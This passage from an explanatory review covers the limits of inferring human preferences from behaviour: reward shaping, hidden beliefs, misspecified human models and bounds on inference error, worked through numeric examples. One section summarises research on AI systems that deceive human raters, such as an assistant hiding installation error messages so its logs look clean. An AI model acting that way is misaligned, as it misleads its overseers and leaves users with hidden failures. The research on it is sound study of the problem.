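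The noise in a person's choices has a hidden cause too. Economists usually attribute it to taste shocks, which are passing wishes that only the person can observe, and assume that the person always takes the best option at that moment. A common version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes instead that the person gets some value from varying their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching settings both models give the same probability to every record of states and actions, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. For a single choice, the same formula also describes a person who makes random mistakes.

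In the lottery example, which reading is correct determines whether blocking the man's ticket purchases helps or harms him. Suppose he values the cash at 2 and the ticket at 1 on average, and so buys a ticket on 27% of Fridays. If those purchases are mistakes, a system that blocks them makes him better off by 0.27 a week. If they come from taste shocks, he buys only on Fridays when he actually prefers the ticket, and blocking them makes him worse off by 0.31 a week.

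### Reward shaping

Some of the reward functions that fit the same choices follow a simple pattern. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Ng and colleagues called this potential-based reward shaping in 1999. The person expects to gain h(s′) on entering the next state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole sequence of actions, these terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. The new reward function therefore leads to the same choices as the old one, for every h.

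The cancellation depends on the person's beliefs about what her actions lead to. Suppose a woman drives to work and cares only about time. The north road takes 20 minutes and the south road takes 30, so she goes north. A shaped reward function could add 100 when she turns onto the south road and subtract 100 when she reaches the end of it. Ignoring discounting, her total for going south is still −30, and she still goes north. Then roadworks divert drivers from the south road to a mountain road, and the trip takes an hour. Her true total for turning south is now −60, but the shaped function gives 100 − 60 = 40, because she never reaches the end of the south road, where the 100 would be subtracted. A navigation system that had learned this function from her driving would send her over the mountain.

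Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues observed a similar failure with a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by a popular imitation method failed completely once the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method, which separates the shaping term from the rest of the reward, let the ant learn a new way to crawl. The proof that this method finds the right reward function assumes that each action always has the same result in a given state and that rewards depend only on the state. Human choices rarely meet either condition, since people care about what they do as well as where they end up.

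An observer can always construct one member of the shaped family by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits any observed behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, but it implies only that people like doing what they usually do. It resembles the greedy reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, except that here the observer already knows that the person is rational.

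### Assumptions that restore identification

Economists estimate preferences regularly, and they manage it by adding assumptions. The usual first step is to give rewards and beliefs a fixed mathematical form with only a few adjustable parameters. They also rely on stronger assumptions about the person:

- **Rational expectations.** People's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. If it rains on 30% of days, the observer sets p to 0.3 for both A and B and infers that both mind getting wet at 10. The right answers are 30 and 5.
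- **An anchor action.** In every state, the observer knows the reward of one action, often by setting it to zero. If the observer also knows the person's beliefs and discount factor, this leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities, and the observer can solve for them. Lee and colleagues used an anchor of this kind in a 2026 study of serialised fiction, where they gave zero reward to a reader who stops reading.
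- **A known reward.** If the observer knows what someone wants, choices can reveal beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues assumed that tennis players want to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to estimate how they thought each serve affected their chances.
- **Several environments.** Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer can recover rewards up to a constant by watching the same agent in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways.

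The downpour in the umbrella example acts as a second environment. It shows that A's dislike of getting wet has a value of 30, and dividing 3 by 30 gives A's earlier belief of 0.1. But this works only because the observer can assume that A has noticed the rain. In less obvious cases, the observer would need to know what the person believes in each environment, which was the original problem.

If any of these assumptions is wrong, it does not show up as an error. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a false anchor still fits the person's choices perfectly but estimates the rewards incorrectly. For example, if readers feel guilty about abandoning a story, part of what looks like enjoyment of the next chapter is relief from guilt.

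Assuming rational expectations is especially problematic for value learning because it rules out false beliefs. The assumption may do little harm when modelling experienced people in a familiar market. In the lottery example, though, it leaves enjoyment of the draw as the only explanation for the man's purchases.

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed in 2021. For example, as long as A's and B's beliefs don't change, an observer can safely predict that both will carry an umbrella that costs 2. A system that only has to make predictions like this can use the product of belief and value without working out each one.

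### Missing knowledge and faulty memory

Many methods implicitly assume that a person knows everything relevant, which is an even stronger assumption than rational expectations. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed can't conclude that they went for a drink, so it may infer that they wanted a walk.

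Suppose the algorithm starts with a 95% probability that the person wants a drink and a 5% probability that they want a walk. In its model, someone who wants a walk goes that way half the time, and someone who wants a drink visits a closed café by mistake 1% of the time. After one trip, the algorithm puts the probability that the person wanted a walk at 72%. If the model also includes a 20% chance that the person doesn't know the closing time, in which case someone who wants a drink is sure to go, the same trip gives a probability of only 11%.

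A person may also know more than the observer does, in which case a sensible plan looks like a strange preference or a mistake. The driver in the earlier example might take the longer road because she has heard about an accident on the shorter one.

If someone keeps forgetting a password, an algorithm given only their keystrokes might infer that they intend to keep resetting it. Modelling them as having limited information doesn't help much, because they chose the password and so once knew it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that people forget some strings of characters and not others. Standard models update beliefs by the rules of probability and don't account for forgetting. Fitting this behaviour would require modelling memory as well as belief.

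Several hidden states can also explain the same act. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may think it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects. Taking the drug reveals a preference for its actual effects only in the last case.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who can't identify an agent's beliefs may still be able to rule out some of its future decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this is possible for AI agents. They assume that each agent has a world model, which represents what causes what, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the agent's situations, its decisions and the resulting utility, but not the world model.

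The main assumption, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding, is that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. Its beliefs about other environments may still differ from the observer's, because many world models make the same predictions about the first environment but different predictions about others.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. In the observed environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. For these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then moves to patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

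The records show that the patients in this group whom treatment 1 helps make up 40% of all patients, and those whom treatment 0 helps make up 20%, so treatment 1 is ahead by 0.2. The records don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure were at this level. The system may believe that all of them would respond only to treatment 1, or that all of them would respond only to treatment 0. It could therefore believe that treatment 1's advantage is anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. In one world model that fits the records, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another, the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer therefore can't rule out either decision.

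For a simple case like this, in which a treatment either succeeds or fails, the theorem reduces to one inequality. Let z be the value to which the new environment fixes a variable. The observer can rule out decision d* because decision d is certain to look better to the agent if and only if

P_d(z and success) + P_d*(z and failure) > 1

Both probabilities come from the original environment. With treatment 1 as d and treatment 0 as d*, they are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6. If the treatments had the same success rates at that level of blood pressure, but more than two thirds of patients in the original environment had it, the sum would exceed 1. The observer would then know that the system preferred treatment 1. Past behaviour is a better guide to what the agent will do when the new conditions are more familiar.

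Watching a grounded agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed and doesn't learn how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an agent believes that its decisions are unfair, in the sense that a person would have fared differently had they belonged to another group. Behaviour can never show whether it does, because the range of gaps in utility that the agent might believe in between the two cases always includes zero and is one unit wide, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1.

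Weaker assumptions give a looser lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1. If the agent's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total probability, this bound falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent cares about something other than the utility that the observer measured, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bound falls to −1, which is no constraint. If a patient who counts as healthy by the observer's measure also counts as healthy by the agent's at least 90% of the time, the bound rises to −0.64.

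Bellot and colleagues study AI systems, and people are harder to predict. Observers of people rarely have a measurement of utility, which is what value learning tries to find. People also make many decisions without being grounded. At least one of A and B is wrong about the rain, for example, and the lottery player may have misjudged the odds for years. On the other hand, the calculation allows the agent to believe anything about cases it hasn't seen, while people share much background knowledge. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the causal structure can tighten the limits, and everyday knowledge of what people tend to believe might do the same.

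### People who are still learning what they like

People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Someone with a new film subscription may watch documentaries for a month before finding out that they prefer thrillers. Their early choices reflect guesses about what they will enjoy, so an observer who treats those choices as informed will infer a taste for documentaries.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can recover in this situation. In each round, the learner picks an action and experiences its reward. The observer sees the action but not the reward, and makes a new estimate of the learner's reward function each round.

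They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average loss shrinks towards zero. Over T rounds, this learner misses at most f(T) in reward compared with always taking the best action. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer can simply guess that the learner's latest action is the best one, and following these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. If f(T) is the square root of T, that is at most 21 over 400 evenings of films, or about 0.05 per evening. When the best action depends on the state, the observer can make a separate guess for each state, and the total loss is then at most the number of states plus f(T).

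The proof that the observer can't recover the size of the rewards needs only a learner who already knows what they like. Suppose someone watches a thriller every evening. They may value thrillers at 1 and documentaries at 0, or both at 0.5. Either way they miss no reward, so both reward functions are compatible with a no-regret learner. The observer's best compromise is to estimate 0.75 for thrillers and 0.25 for documentaries, which is wrong by 0.25 in both cases. The total error grows in proportion to the number of evenings, whatever method the observer uses. By the same argument, the observer also can't recover how often a noisy chooser with these rewards would pick each film.

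This matters when the best option is no longer available. If the service drops its thrillers, one of these viewers would be happy with a documentary, and the other would get nothing from the subscription.

A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more, even when they base their choices on estimates of the rewards that only gradually approach the truth. If the learner's accumulated estimation error grows like the square root of T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error goes to zero. This result requires the observer to know β and fix the overall level of the rewards. The guarantee is weaker for options that the learner rarely picks, since the observer has little evidence about them.

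Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that an observer of a Boltzmann learner can always match the learner's choice probabilities or find their best action with similar guarantees.

Both results rely on the observed person eventually learning. Someone who watches a film knows afterwards whether they enjoyed it, but a driver who never wears a seat belt may go for decades without the crash that would correct his estimate of the risk. An observer who assumes that he is a no-regret learner will treat his lasting habit as evidence that driving without a belt is best for him.

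### Raters who see only part of what an AI system did

The people whose ratings train language models also have beliefs that cannot be observed. The Bradley-Terry rule treats a rater's choice as a judgement of the two responses, but raters can only judge what they think the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when raters see only part of the system's behaviour.

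In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages. A log without errors may mean that the assistant left the computer alone or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the message. Lang and colleagues represent the rater's belief as B(s | o), the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events s after seeing the observation o. If G(s) is the real value of a course of events, the rater judges the observation by its average value under that belief:

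G_B(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The rater then compares two observations by the Boltzmann rule, using these averages as their values.

Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to fix. If a rater thinks a clean log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, they will value it at −0.5. Because this is better than −4, ordinary training on these ratings will favour hiding the failure over showing it. A rater with the same values who thought that more than 80% of clean logs hid a failure would prefer the visible failure. What the assistant learns about honesty therefore depends on the rater's beliefs as well as their values.

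Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which each course of events always produces the same observation. A system that maximises how good its work looks is either truly optimal or shows at least one of two faults. With deceptive inflation, it makes raters overestimate its work more than they would if it behaved optimally. With overjustification, it does worse work in order to make a better impression, for instance by cluttering the log with detail. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about everything they couldn't see would not cause this problem, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

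Designers could try to correct for what raters believe. If raters see everything and follow the Boltzmann rule, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every course of events up to a constant. If raters see only part of what happens, comparisons may not determine these values, even when the designers know the raters' beliefs exactly. In the software example, we could raise the value of an untouched computer by 1 and lower the value of a hidden failure by 9. The expected value of the clean log would stay the same, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so no comparison between logs could show whether a hidden failure is worth −5 or −14. Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret in some settings and disappears in others.

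*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or a proof is correct, because it isn't realistic to ask for the rater's probability for every possible course of events. The value of a course of events is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater estimates this value by doing the same sum with the features they believe are present.

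They illustrate the idea with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only hovering in front of the ball. If the designers know that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping, not hovering.

On this approach, even false beliefs can be good evidence about values. Suppose an evaluator scores a video 5 when they think the hand grasped the ball smoothly, and 4 when they think it grasped the ball clumsily. Then grasping is worth 4 to them and smoothness 1, even if the hand never touched the ball. But if they believed that every successful grasp was smooth and every failure clumsy, it would be impossible to tell from their scores how much they valued each. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's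 beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

The calculation assumes that the designers know what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by letting designers use a broader model, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, if those features can be translated into the ones people use. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this suggestion.

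In practice, any estimate of a rater's beliefs will contain errors, and these carry over into the inferred values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how this happens when a system infers beliefs about a hidden state from an imperfect model of the surroundings. The imperfect model leads to wrong beliefs, which distort the features of each recorded sequence of events, and this distortion affects the reward function that the system learns from preferences.

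The umbrella example shows how large such errors can be. A's choices show that belief times dislike equals 3. A's belief is really 0.1, so the dislike is 30. An observer who puts the belief at 0.15 infers a dislike of 20, while one who puts it at 0.01 infers 300. In the second case, an error of nine percentage points makes the inferred dislike ten times too large. Such errors distort the inferred value most when the probability is small, as it is when a driver estimates his chance of crashing on the way to work.

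## Misspecification: when no version of the model fits the person

The observer who put A's belief at 0.01 had the right kind of model with one wrong number in it. But most models of people leave out something about how the person thinks, so no choice of numbers would make them right. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives exactly the true distribution of the data, and misspecified otherwise.

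Designers usually train a model by choosing the parameters that predict the data best. Under some technical conditions, those parameters approach the true ones as the data grow, but only if the model is well-specified, because a misspecified model has no true parameters.

### A straight line through a curve

Steinhardt illustrates the problem with a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. Suppose passengers rate their irritation at a late train, and the rating equals the square of the delay in hours. An analyst who expects a straight line fits one to a large number of delays, spread evenly between zero and one hour. The best line is

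irritation = delay − 0.17

In that range the line is never off by more than 0.17. For a three-hour delay, though, it predicts a rating of 2.8, and the real one is 9. A second analyst, who has only seen delays of two to three hours, finds a different line:

irritation = 5 × delay − 6.17

This line is just as accurate in its own range, but it implies that passengers enjoy a one-hour delay.

More data usually fixes overfitting, but recording millions more delays of under an hour would only make the first analyst's slope estimate of 1 more precise. The best-fitting line depends on which delays were recorded, so the model gives no single estimate of how much an extra hour of delay irritates people.

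A reader of Steinhardt's post argued that a capable enough learner would notice the poor fit and try other curves until it found a well-specified one. That is a fair reply about trains, because enough data would reveal the bend in the curve, but for people, the models the learner tries would have to include a correct account of human thought. Another reader suspected that only a model of every neuron would predict a person perfectly.

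### A variable called utility

A person's values may be real even when the model is wrong, unlike the slope of the analyst's line. But Steinhardt argues that labelling a variable "utility" doesn't make its fitted value an estimate of what the person wants. The variable takes whatever value makes the predictions most accurate, and people's preferences may not even have the form of a utility function.

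His example is a customer who prefers cold drinks on warm days, and a model that has no data on the temperature. Suppose a cold drink is worth 2 more to her than a hot one on warm days and 2 less on cool days, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. She buys the cold drink on 88% of warm days and 12% of cool ones. If half the days are warm, the model infers that she is indifferent, which isn't true on any day. From a summer in which nine days out of ten are warm, it infers that cold drinks are worth 1.4 more to her than hot ones, and from a winter in which nine out of ten are cool, 1.4 less.

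If the data include something correlated with temperature, such as whether she bought sunscreen, the model may treat it as the cause of her taste. Steinhardt thinks the same problem matters more in timber auctions, where the designers need to know what bidders really want in order to predict how they would bid under different rules.

The drinks model matches the share of cold drinks exactly in each season, so its fault shows only when someone compares the seasons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) helps to explain how a wrong model can fit well by distinguishing two faults. With statistical misspecification, the algorithm can't represent the quantities it is meant to estimate, such as the person's true choice probabilities. With behavioural misspecification, the person doesn't decide the way the model assumes. In that case the model still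 yields a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's.

The Boltzmann model can fit almost any policy, so it passes Steinhardt's test on behaviour in one environment even when it is wrong about how values lead to behaviour. A learner that tries another model only after a poor fit would therefore never replace the Boltzmann model.

### Nine days of putting off a task

Steinhardt and Evans simulated what happens when a model leaves out one common bias. A woman has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which doesn't change it. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day she waits. After the ninth day she can no longer earn the reward. The observer knows how much working lowers her utility and tries to infer R, which represents how much she cares about the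 task.

A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting only reduces the reward. This woman waits for eight days and works on the ninth. Hyperbolic discounting can explain her behaviour. In the usual form of hyperbolic discounting, a person counts a reward or effort that is t days away at 1/(1 + kt) of its full size. Suppose that k is 1, the effort of working counts as −1, and the reward R is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She waits, and makes the same comparison the next morning. On the last day, she would lose the reward if she didn't work, so she works.

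Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to this behaviour. One assumes that she chooses optimally apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After she had waited six days, the first model gave a very high probability that R is below 1, which would mean the task isn't worth the work to her. The second model never gave this a high probability.

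A simplified calculation that fixes β at 3 and compares R = 2.5 with R = 0 shows where the first model's confidence comes from. If R is 2.5, putting the task off for a day is almost as good as doing it now, so a noisy but otherwise rational person waits about half the time. The chance that she waits six days in a row is 1 in 64. If R is 0, she waits 95% of the time, and the chance of six days in a row is 75%. The record is therefore about 48 times as likely if R is 0 as if R is 2.5.

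On the ninth day she does the work, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about the task. The first model can now fit the whole record only with a high noise level. Very noisy choices contain little information about R, so the model's estimate of R ends up not much higher than it was at the start. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models.

The second model did better because its designers had included her actual bias, but it only allowed for the possibility that she cared. It would be misspecified for someone who delayed for another reason, such as fear of a bad review.

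### Ninety-nine boring days

Choosing between models by predictive accuracy can also favour the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, and a perfect model of the goal predicts all 100. A third model has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, so it incorrectly predicts days off on day 30 and day 60. It gets 98 days right, one fewer than the model that is wrong about what the person wants.

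Bayesian inference leads to the same conclusion. If each model assigns a probability of 99% to the action it predicts, one extra mistake divides a model's likelihood by 99. An observer initially undecided between enjoyment and the nearly right model of the goal would end up 99% sure of enjoyment.

The mistake shows when the person's options change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will take it, but the enjoyment model predicts more boring work. A system that relied on this model might look for more boring tasks for the person. The model is wrong a smaller share of the time when the plan is longer, and over 1,000 days it would be right 99.9% of the time.

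People who work towards a goal may not behave quite like people who enjoy the work. A student with an exam to pass, for example, skips the chapters that won't come up. A model that included the goal would predict such details better, and so might be more accurate overall. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but give a counterexample from language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better, perhaps because the trees matter only in uncommon cases. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, which here would include the one for day 100, and focusing on their accuracy.

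The available data make long-term plans even harder to recognise. Steinhardt and Evans expect designers to have many short records of different people and few long records of the same person. A snapshot of 100 people, each on a different day of the same 100-day plan, would show 99 doing boring work and one achieving something. A snapshot of 99 people who like boring work and one who is ambitious would look the same.

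### Small errors that reverse a preference

No model of a person is likely to be perfect, so value learning needs slightly wrong models to give only slightly wrong values. Skalse and Abate examined whether they do in two papers. Both papers assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the observer knows the person's complete policy, so the errors they find would remain even with unlimited data.

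*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. For the Boltzmann model, the best policies match if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. The chess player who finds the best move 55% of the time meets this condition. The lottery player does not if he only wants money, because he takes the worse option on four Fridays out of five.

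If the inferred reward function must also rank all the inferior policies correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The paper finds that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function.

This first analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish a trivial error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance measure called STARC in their 2024 paper. STARC removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms. It then scales what is left to the same size and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If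 the distance is small, optimising one function instead of the other causes little regret.

By this measure, the Boltzmann model is safe only for people who act as a Boltzmann chooser would with a slightly different reward function. If the model's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the person falls outside this group, and no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible.

Suppose an evening out is worth 269 to a man, the hangover is worth −300 to him the next day, and his discount factor is 0.9 per day. Going out is worth 269 − 270 = −1 to him, so with β = 1 he goes out 27% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the hangover but puts the discount factor at 0.91 infers that the evening is worth 272, because 272 − 273 is also −1. With the man's real discount factor, going out would then be worth 272 − 270 = +2, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the preference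 implied by the inferred reward function.

The example needs two large rewards that almost cancel out, and the proof also relies on making such rewards large enough. Some restrictions on the reward function remove the problem. For instance, if only one event carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the transition function. In a human model, this function can represent what people believe their actions lead to, so the result also applies to an observer who is slightly wrong about someone's beliefs. Their example uses a slippery grid. Someone who steps right lands on the square directly to the right or on one of the two squares diagonal to it, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for the square directly to the right and 0 for the diagonals, and another gives −1 for the square directly to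 the right and 2 for either diagonal. A step to the right averages 1 under both, so seeing the person step right doesn't show which is correct. Where nobody slips, the same step earns 3 under the first function and −1 under the second.

Their most general result is that the inferred reward function can be the opposite of the true one even when the human model's predictions are close to the truth for every reward function. This holds if similar reward functions lead to similar policies in the model, as they do in the Boltzmann model. Inference can fail in this way because weak preferences barely affect behaviour. With β = 1, someone who values cake at 0.01 more than salad picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the model can reverse the inferred preference.

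Skalse and Abate concede that this example isn't very worrying, since few people have reward functions so close to zero. But setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a large function can consist almost entirely of shaping terms that don't affect choices. The theorem would not apply if designers could also rule out such functions and assume that the person's effective preferences are strong. The analysis is also a worst case, so a model fails if it fails for a single pair of reward functions, however improbable. Skalse and Abate suggest that a more probabilistic version may suit designers who know which reward functions are likely.

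### A limit on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real policy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the actions the person takes. A perfect model has a divergence of zero.

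The first theorem shows that inference can go badly wrong even when the human model is nearly correct. When actions can vary continuously, for any dataset and any human model there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is more than half its maximum. The recorded actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take.

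Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ represents which end they prefer. They set it to 1, so an observer using the Boltzmann model infers that they prefer high settings. But they may prefer low settings and have a strange attraction to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this attraction hardly changes their overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the settings the observer happened to record.

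Their second theorem limits the error:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

The average is over possible datasets, and D is the model's divergence in the states that the person actually visits. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Only one value of θ fits the data best when the observer uses the correct human model.
- Both the real policy and the assumed one are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c.

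The second assumption is that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Many natural biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple maze that doesn't. In that maze, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but a poor move when θ is in between.

The choice between cake and salad illustrates the limit. Suppose θ is how much more the person values cake than salad, and that it lies between −2 and 2, with a true value of 1. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the person picks cake 73% of the time, but this person is slightly noisier and picks it 70% of the time. The divergence is 0.0024 and c is about 0.09, so the error in θ is at most about 0.23. The model infers a θ of 0.85, so the actual error is 0.15.

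The limit can be much looser in larger problems. Hong and colleagues also calculate how much a false belief about the effects of actions can raise the divergence. Their grid experiments had five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, so the formula multiplies the error in the belief by 2 × 5 × 4 / 0.02² = 100,000. An error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 1,000, which is too loose a limit to be useful, so the case for optimism rests mainly on the experiments.

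Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three small grid worlds who could head past squares of lava for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stopping point worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. They made the person underestimate this chance or discount the future too steeply, then inferred the goal's value with a model that assumed neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the model and the person. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, where they inferred the pad's position from simulated pilots who either misjudged the thrust or were still learning.

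They also recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They then blended this human policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions and used each blend as the assumed human model. The more of the human policy a blend contained, the more accurately they could infer the landing pad's location with it.

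These results suggest that small errors often do little harm, but the tests were easy in some respects. Each had a single unknown number, which makes the assumption of a unique answer much easier to meet. The blends also approached the correct human model in a straight line, whereas researchers trying to improve a real human model don't have the correct one to blend in.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

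| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Any, unless designers can exclude some | Those described by θ, with a unique best fit |
| Condition on the human model | For the result on small errors in behaviour, similar rewards lead to similar policies | Real and assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ |
| Error in the reward function | Change in the ranking of policies | Squared distance between parameters |
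| Kind of guarantee | Holds for every possible reward function | Holds on average over datasets |

The dessert examples show why the theorems are compatible. If a person prefers cake by 0.01 and the model infers that they prefer salad by 0.01, the error in θ is only 0.02, but the STARC distance is 1 because the ranking has reversed. If the person prefers cake by 1 and the model infers 0.85, the error in θ is larger, at 0.15, but the STARC distance is 0 because cake still ranks first.

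Skalse and Abate criticise the distance between parameters as a measure for this reason. Their measure seems better for a system that will act on the inferred values, because it limits the regret. They also object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that real data rarely determine a unique reward function. Reward shaping alone prevents a unique answer, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that switching to a different estimation method can't help.

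Hong and colleagues set aside the question of whether the answer is unique, treating it as a separate issue. They also warn that relying on their limit where log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

Their limit is most informative when designers already know what kinds of things a person cares about and only need to estimate how much. Learning where someone wants to land a spacecraft is close to this case. The negative theorems matter more when almost any reward function is possible, which is closer to the problem of learning human values in general.

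More recent work bounds particular errors while assuming that the rest of the human model is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separately bounds the errors from estimating the policy and from approximating action values, but only for people who decide as the model assumes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* shows that errors in inferred beliefs distort the features of each recorded sequence by at most a constant multiple of the size of those errors. A condition much like log-concavity then bounds the effect on the learned reward function. The proof assumes that the ratings would follow the usual logistic rule exactly if the features were correct.

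### Options the person never considered

A model can also be wrong about which options someone had. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. If an algorithm treats the reflex as a choice, it may infer that he preferred hitting his attacker to holding back, when he may not have been able to hold back.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this problem in general. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

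In simulated grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues varied the routes a person could demonstrate and the routes included in the robot's model of that person. They measured regret against a robot whose model had the correct routes. The median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so the robot often chose an equally good route despite its error. They also prove that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from the real and assumed sets of options, and if each pairing of real and assumed sets is as likely as the same pairing swapped. Each harmful mismatch is then offset by an equally helpful one.

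Some errors were much larger than the average. The worst occurred when the robot thought the best route was available but the person couldn't demonstrate it, and each side also had options the other lacked. In extreme cases, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for their true reward function, and the robot learned roughly the opposite of what they wanted.

One experiment gave a simulated person a bias that real people might plausibly have, the assumption that every route had to end at the square labelled "goal". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot inferred that the person had deliberately rejected the safer route. Its regret was 0.666, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

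## Overfitting in models of people

The robot in the lava world went wrong because its model of the person was too narrow. A wider model could allow the person a separate bias, habit or blind spot in every situation, but it could then fit any record of behaviour, including accidents, and this overfitting would make its predictions about new behaviour worse.

### Ten desserts

Suppose an observer watches someone choose between cake and salad ten times, each time in a different setting, such as the office, a party or a station café. The person picks cake seven times. The setting actually makes no difference, and the person has a 70% chance of picking cake in each one.

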